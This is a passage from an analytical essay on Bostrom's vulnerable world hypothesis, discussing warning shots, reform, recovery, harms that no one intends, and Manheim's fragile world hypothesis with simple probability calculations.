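If disasters come in different sizes, people may suffer a small one first and learn from it. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. According to Bostrom, controls on access to dangerous pathogens have become more important since then, and American institutions must now assess whether the staff who handle these pathogens are suitable. He considers the controls weak because they aren't coordinated globally, so someone with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules, and because they still concentrate on biological materials when information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

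Reform can lower d a good deal if devastation takes many separate attacks. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of prompting a reform that ends the threat. The chance of reaching the threshold before reform is almost zero if it takes 123 attacks, 28% if it takes 13, and 90% if it takes two. If it takes only one, there can be no warning. These reforms lower d from 0.6 to 0.44 with a success rate of 1%, but only from 0.4 to 0.38 with a success rate of 0.1%, because the remaining danger then comes almost entirely from technologies that need only one or two uses. d can't fall below 0.2 while there is a one in five chance that the first use kills everyone, however quickly people learn.

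The example assumes that the attacks are far enough apart for people to react. Bostrom worries that they might not be. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anyone could use it for mass destruction. People might then have only hours or days between seeing the vulnerability and needing protection against it. They could even need protection before they see the vulnerability, if they deny the danger or if nobody can safely explain it in public.

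A first attack might also prompt imitation as well as reform, because Bostrom thinks destroying a city would become a much more obvious thing to do once somebody had done it. We can therefore take less comfort from small disasters, though it is unclear how much less.

Even when everyone has seen a warning, they may do little about it. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but Bostrom points out that several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He finds the record on global warming discouraging too. But the Montreal Protocol succeeded in dealing with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases suggest that a warning works better when the remedy is cheap and no country gives up much power by adopting it.

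Whether a warning counts against the hypothesis also depends on how people respond to it. Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would regard universal surveillance as urgent. Such a response might save civilization, but only by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which the hypothesis already allows for. Only a response within that condition, such as better vaccines or ordinary checks on laboratory staff, is a reason to think the hypothesis false.

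### Recovery

Civilization might also recover from a disaster. Bostrom's definition takes this into account for the economy but not for deaths. World output mostly recovered within a few years of the Great Depression, so even a much deeper slump of that length would not count as devastation. But the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, would count no matter how well the survivors did afterwards. At the present rate of growth, the population would return to its old size in about twenty years, but that would do little to make up for the deaths.

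The possibility of recovery is therefore an objection mainly to the existential-catastrophe variant of the hypothesis. It seems a fairly good objection for disasters that kill most but not all people, although a surviving society might still face the same dangerous technology. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, thinks some self-sufficient group could probably survive even an almost complete collapse of the food supply. He adds that such groups could have trouble staying hidden in a closely connected world. A gradual collapse would cause shortages first, and desperate people would take huge risks to capture the remaining supplies.

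### Harm with no culprit

Unlike the disasters discussed so far, a Type 2b vulnerability involves no attacker. Large numbers of people each do a little damage because they benefit from it, and none of them intends any harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half of them. If people were twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% instead of 1% to tempt them, the change would prevent devastation only when the saving fell between those two figures.

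Small harms don't always give a useful warning either. Bostrom describes a version of global warming in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures shoot up. By the time people noticed, they might already have done most of the damage.

Manheim's fragile world hypothesis doesn't even require individual actions to be harmful. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. His simplest calculation is for a system that fails if any part fails. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With 100 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63% chance of failing that year.

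It is the same calculation as the one for finding at least one black ball among many independent inventions, and it has similar limits. Real systems have spare parts and substitutes. And if failures are independent, many separate systems are very unlikely to fail together, as complete collapse would require. Manheim recognizes this, so his argument for collapse relies on correlated failures. His best example is metallic car paint. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint got pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

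Manheim gives three conditions for collapse:

- People can't replace the complex systems with simpler ones, perhaps because the old equipment and skills have gone.
- Failures are rare enough for people to build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace before one fails.
- When failures do come, they spread from one system to another or have a common cause.

The second condition reverses the argument about warnings. Small failures make people look for weaknesses and pay to fix them, so a long period without failures lets hidden weaknesses accumulate. Manheim calls this a "Complexity Overhang" in a 2018 draft. Companies fix enough problems to prevent most small failures, but they have little reason to pay for protecting everyone else, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure would bring down many others. On this view, a long period without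 failures is slightly worrying, whereas for a Type 1 technology the absence of attacks is at least some evidence of safety.

Manheim's account of how collapse could happen is stronger than his case that it is inevitable. A pigment shortage is far less serious than the end of civilization, and he concedes that the risk is probably not yet critical. He also accepts that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, and that technology might come to make other important systems more robust. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, when Covid disrupted nearly every country at once, and had recovered by the end of 2021. That is evidence against extreme fragility today, though Covid left power stations, factories and farms physically intact.

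Fragility can also make a deliberate attack more destructive. Sotos notes that a weapon doesn't have to be very lethal if it disrupts services that a crowded world depends on. If the resulting shortages multiplied the deaths from each attack by ten, a technology at the ten-million level would do as much harm as one at the hundred-million level. With a success rate of 0.1%, this would raise d from 0.4 to 0.6. Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is about whole sets of technologies and not only single ones, because a technology's danger depends so much on what surrounds it.

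Defenders reply that one easily made destructive technology is enough. The hypothesis could also be true because harm accumulates, so the four factors would understate the total chance of collapse. If the chance of collapse through accumulation were 5%, the running example's 10% would become a total between 10% and 15%, depending on how often both happened in the same future. But this second route doesn't support the defenders' reply. Someone who relies on it is no longer arguing that one technology is enough and has to show how multiple technologies interact, a complication the reply was meant to avoid.

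Accumulation also weakens the link between the hypothesis and surveillance. Manheim points out that better preventive policing would not reduce the risk from fragility, since that risk doesn't depend on anyone planning harm. He recommends research into technologies that make society more resilient, and thinks that global governance and some limits on technological development could help. If accumulation made the hypothesis more probable, it would strengthen the case for those measures, but not for constant surveillance of everyone.
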